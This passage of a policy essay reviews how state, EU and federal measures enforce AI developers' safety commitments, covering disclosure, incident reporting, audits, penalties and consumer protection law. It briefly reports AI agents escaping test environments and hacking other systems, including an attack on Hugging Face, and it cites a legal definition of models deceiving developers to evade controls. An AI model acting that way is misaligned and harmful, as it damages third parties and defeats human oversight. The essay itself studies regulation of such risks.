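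The law's ban on false statements may cover more. It prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk, wherever the statements appear. Under that wording, a company that falsely claimed to have run a safety test could be liable even if it had promised the test only in a blog post. The ban exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, so it would rarely apply to a company that sincerely promised something and later changed its mind.

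Companies may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. They have to describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. An investigator could therefore check later whether a redaction was made for one of those reasons or to hide something embarrassing.

Incident reports are less open. A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The public can't request these reports. From January 2027, the office must publish an annual summary of anonymised, combined information. This will give readers some idea of how many incidents the office reviewed, but they won't be able to check whether a particular company reported on time, as they can for clinical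 trials.

California legislators removed several stronger provisions before they passed the bill. Earlier versions required independent audits from 2030 and set a maximum penalty of $10 million, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The amendments also dropped the requirement that companies publicly disclose their assessments of risk from using their models internally. New York similarly cut its maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

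The cuts to SB 53 left California with a law that relies on companies to report on themselves, in a field where outsiders often can't tell whether the reports are right. Without those cuts, the state might have had no law, because the governor had vetoed a broader bill in 2024 and industry groups opposed SB 53 or wanted it amended further.

### A new office and a new audit

New York's RAISE Act copies much of California's law but gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. It also creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services that can issue regulations. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by the lawyers Pozza, Scott and White (2026), notes that the office could require further reporting, including on what happens after an incident. New York could therefore require follow-up without passing another law.

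The office can also fine a company $1,000 a day, after notice and a hearing, for failing to file a disclosure statement or to correct false information. A daily fine gives the company a reason to fix the problem quickly, but the statement covers only the company's names, addresses and major owners. New York has no comparable daily fine for failing to file a safety report, and only the attorney general can pursue that violation.

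Illinois adopted the audit requirement that California dropped. According to DLA Piper (2026), its governor signed SB 315 in July 2026, making Illinois the third state to require transparency from developers of the most advanced models and the first to require outside audits. Most of the law takes effect in January 2027, and the audits begin a year later (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*).

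The auditor must examine whether the company has substantially complied with the law, assess its internal controls, and identify any material deviations. According to Cooley (2026), a law firm that advises technology companies, the company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted version of the report. It must also give the report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

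This improves on self-reporting but leaves out much of what worked in Gujarat. The AI company still chooses its auditor. The law bars specified conflicts of interest, but an auditor with no other ties to the company may want to be hired again next year. Illinois could remove that incentive by having someone other than the companies choose and pay the auditors.

The Illinois audits have one advantage over certification in the chemical industry: the findings go to an official who can seek penalties. The law firm Cooley warns developers that an audit report could show regulators where a company's practice falls short of its policy. That is a risk for the company, but it is also the most plausible way for an audit to change behaviour. Cooley also advises companies to consider legal privilege, which can keep some communications with lawyers confidential. Auditors may learn less if companies claim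 it widely.

The wait until 2028 has a practical justification. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* points out that it allows about a year and a half to build the necessary expertise. An audit by people who don't understand the models could give false reassurance. Until then, though, companies will release many models that the law doesn't require an auditor to examine.

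### The European Commission's powers

Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models itself, restrict their access to the European market and fine their providers, The Next Web reported that month. The EU can therefore have models checked by a body that their providers neither choose nor pay.

Restricting market access is the closest any current AI law comes to the penalties that worked elsewhere. Factories in Bangladesh could lose their buyers if they refused to make repairs, and soy farmers could lose most of their market if they cleared forest. An AI company that can't sell in Europe loses future revenue on top of any fine.

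The threat is credible only if the Commission uses these powers. On 4 December 2026, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, because both had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the law's research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, the Commission could have little power over the experiments that have caused the most alarm, despite having strong powers over released models.

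### The White House Accord

The federal government has chosen a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control: technical controls on the models, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the company's board.

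The original text had no deadlines. On 3 December, the White House announced that by 31 December each company would form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls. The companies also committed to having minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. They will only "aim" to have a board committee review compliance by then, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

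These dates make the accord much easier to check. A company that has not hired an auditor by the end of December will have missed the deadline. But Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could keep the promise by signing a contract on 31 December, even if the audit took years. The auditor's reports go to the board committee, and none of the four commitments requires the company to publish them.

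Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. His adviser David Sacks praised the companies for accepting responsibility. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the agreement as only "a start". Both descriptions could prove right, since the accord's measures could still be put into law. For now, it includes dates and some checking, but no penalty.

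Federal policy could also weaken the state laws. According to Gallagher, the White House recommended in March 2026 that Congress override state AI laws, but proposed no federal requirements for safety frameworks or independent verification. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. If Congress overrode the state laws without adding federal requirements, companies' safety frameworks could go back to being voluntary pledges.

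### Assessors inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have already given some outsiders more access than the state laws require. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that six staff from METR, the nonprofit evaluator, would have access similar to its employees'. It compared them to the examiners regulators place inside banks. Anthropic can't veto the METR staff's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

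OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in mid-November. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Even a well-designed audit would face the problem that much of the evidence is inside the company. Both arrangements address this. A resident assessor could find out whether OpenAI assigned a risk tier without publishing it, or whether staff carried out a promised review. The right to publish also matters because outsiders can't act on findings that only the company sees.

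The comparison with bank examiners is limited because examiners work for a regulator with legal powers, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI chose their assessors and no law would stop them from ending the arrangements. Redactions are reasonable if they protect security or people's privacy, but readers need to know roughly what is missing and why. A delay could do more harm when the finding concerns a model already in use, so the agreements would be stronger if they set a maximum delay. The assessors' first few reports will show more about their independence than the announcements can.

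### How large are the penalties?

California, New York and Illinois can each seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation, and New York and Illinois can seek $3 million for later ones. The European maximum fine for providers of general-purpose models is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

| Maximum penalty | Company with $500 million in revenue | Company with $20 billion in revenue |
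|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 0.2% of revenue | 0.005% of revenue |
| $3 million | 0.6% of revenue | 0.015% of revenue |
| 3% of turnover | $15 million | $600 million |

The smaller company in the table barely meets the revenue threshold in the state laws. The larger company's revenue is close to Anthropic's reported annualized revenue in early 2026, according to Gallagher. A company of that size takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes, and the European maximum equals nearly 11 days of its revenue. For the smaller company, the alternative European maximum of €15 million is about the same as 3% of turnover.

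A flat cap therefore matters less as a company grows, while a percentage cap rises with revenue. The larger fine can matter more even if it is unlikely. If the company with $20 billion in revenue thought there was a 1% chance of the maximum European fine, its expected cost would be $6 million, six times a certain $1 million fine in California. This calculation doesn't predict what either regulator will do, since neither has to seek the maximum.

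The state penalties apply per violation. The Midas Project alleges at least three violations over OpenAI's missing risk tiers, which would expose the company to up to $3 million in California. If a company broke the same commitment in all three states, each could seek a penalty once its law was in force, but the total for three first violations would still be $3 million. A company found to have broken the law could also lose customers or investors, which might hurt it much more than the fine.

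It is too early to judge how likely states are to impose penalties. The New York and Illinois laws haven't taken effect, so neither state can enforce them yet. The caption of California's suit against OpenAI lists laws other than SB 53, and the company denies breaking SB 53.

### Making a voluntary statement enforceable

American consumer protection law forbids deceptive business practices, so a developer that tells customers it has a safeguard may be liable if the claim misleads them, even if no law required it to make the claim. Consumer protection law covers ordinary products and customers, whereas the state AI laws focus on disasters.

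In October 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about their safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards. *OpenAI Report Card*, a web page by critics of OpenAI, describes this as part of a broader investigation into whether leading AI companies have put consumers at risk. Through such a demand, the FTC can get internal evidence that journalists and users can't obtain, though the demand is not a finding of wrongdoing.

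The same month, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, following Florida's suit in June. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, Tech Policy Press reported. OpenAI points to its "industry-leading age-specific protections" and says it wants to work with states on industry-wide rules. A court will have to decide whether OpenAI's claims were misleading, which is a different question from whether it delivered each feature it announced.

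Deception law works best against specific claims about things that already exist. A false claim that employees review every alert would be easier to challenge than an aim to notify parents within an hour or a promise of "plenty of notice". Companies that fear liability may also make fewer promises, much as companies announced fewer share buybacks after American regulators required more disclosure. The promises they still made would be more reliable.

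The other way to make a promise binding is to negotiate it while the company needs something. In October 2025, OpenAI wanted to restructure its business, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware could have objected. OpenAI signed a memorandum of understanding with California that left its original nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, in control of the new for-profit company. One condition was that, within a year, the foundation appoint another director who did not also sit on the for-profit company's board.

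The foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, on 9 September 2026, which *OpenAI Report Card* says was about six weeks before the deadline. OpenAI therefore kept its promise on time. Its critics accept this but say it met only the minimum. They object that nine of the foundation's 11 directors still sit on both boards, and they suspect that OpenAI timed the appointment to improve its image after its agents attacked Hugging Face.

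These objections are mostly about how little the memorandum required. If California had wanted a majority of separate directors, it could have tried to negotiate one. The critics also have doubts about the condition that the foundation properly staff and resource its safety committee. Those doubts are harder to resolve because, although outsiders can count directors, they can't easily tell how much time or support a committee needs.

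The memorandum resembles the consent conditions on a mine or a road more closely than any of the AI laws do, because the state attached terms before giving OpenAI something it wanted. Like those conditions, it leaves the state with less leverage once the company has what it wanted. Future restructurings might give officials another opportunity, but they can't rely on a company needing their consent at the right moment.

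### Who should write the standards?

SB 53 lets companies write the rules that the state then enforces. According to Gallagher's summary, Dean Ball considers this flexibility arguably a strength, because AI is changing too quickly for legislators to define the best standards and technologists should take the lead. Anthropic's experience supports part of this argument. Its tests proved less conclusive than it had expected, and a law that fixed them in place could have required tests that no longer measured the risk.

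The Midas Project agrees that legislators shouldn't write technical standards, but doesn't want companies to write their own either. Gallagher argues that auditing won't help much if the standards are weak, because a company can pass by promising little. In American accounting, a nonprofit board of experts writes the standards that companies' auditors apply, and a federal regulator oversees the board.

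Gallagher also describes a proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark for "regulatory markets". The government would decide what outcomes it wanted, then license competing private bodies to work out how to achieve them. This could keep standards up to date without leaving them to the developers. But if developers could choose among the private bodies, they might favour the most lenient, as plants in Gujarat did with auditors. The government would have to be willing to withdraw the licence of a body that competed by being lenient.

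The case for flexibility is much stronger for technical tests than for procedures. Nobody can be sure which test will be best in three years for measuring a model's ability to help with a cyberattack. But a legislator doesn't need to know that to require a company to date its evaluations, identify the version it tested, or give notice before weakening a commitment. Those rules would suit almost any technology, and they would have helped outsiders judge several disputes over Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

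Some AI companies have supported stronger rules. Anthropic supported SB 53, and after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI wrote to California's governor asking for additions to the law, including independent audits and shutdown controls. *OpenAI Report Card* objects that OpenAI's own reforms remain voluntary. A company can reasonably want its rivals bound by the same rules, but it can hire an auditor and publish the results before any law requires it to.

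### How little the laws give individuals

The state laws are mainly about catastrophic risk. California defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. New York's definition is very similar.

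Most promises that AI companies have made to particular groups fall outside this definition. It does not cover a missing tool for artists, a late alert to a parent, or a sexualised image of someone who did not consent. The shooting in Tumbler Ridge killed eight people, which is far below its death threshold. A developer could publish everything these laws require and still break all its promises to creators, families and subscribers.

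SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and loss of control of a model, or theft of its weights, that causes death or injury. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, but only if this happens outside tests designed to elicit it and materially increases catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents filling a wiki with posts would probably not qualify.

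Affected people can't enforce the three laws themselves. Only state attorneys general can seek penalties, although New York's new office can also impose daily fines over disclosure statements. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427*, published by Public.Law, expressly creates no private right to sue under New York's law. Leaving enforcement to attorneys general has some advantages, since they can set aside weak claims and seek changes that help everyone. Private suits might also discourage companies from disclosing problems. People can still sue under other laws, as families from Tumbler Ridge have done, but they have to show that the company wronged them in a way those laws recognise.

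California requires developers to give people a way to contact them, but it sets no deadline for a reply. Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents to the state, which must review reports from developers but only "may" review reports from the public.

Employees have a stronger right. A large developer must let staff who work on critical safety risks report serious dangers or violations anonymously. It must then give the person who made the report monthly updates on its investigation and response. Legislators could adapt that duty for people outside the company, such as the artists who were waiting for Media Manager.
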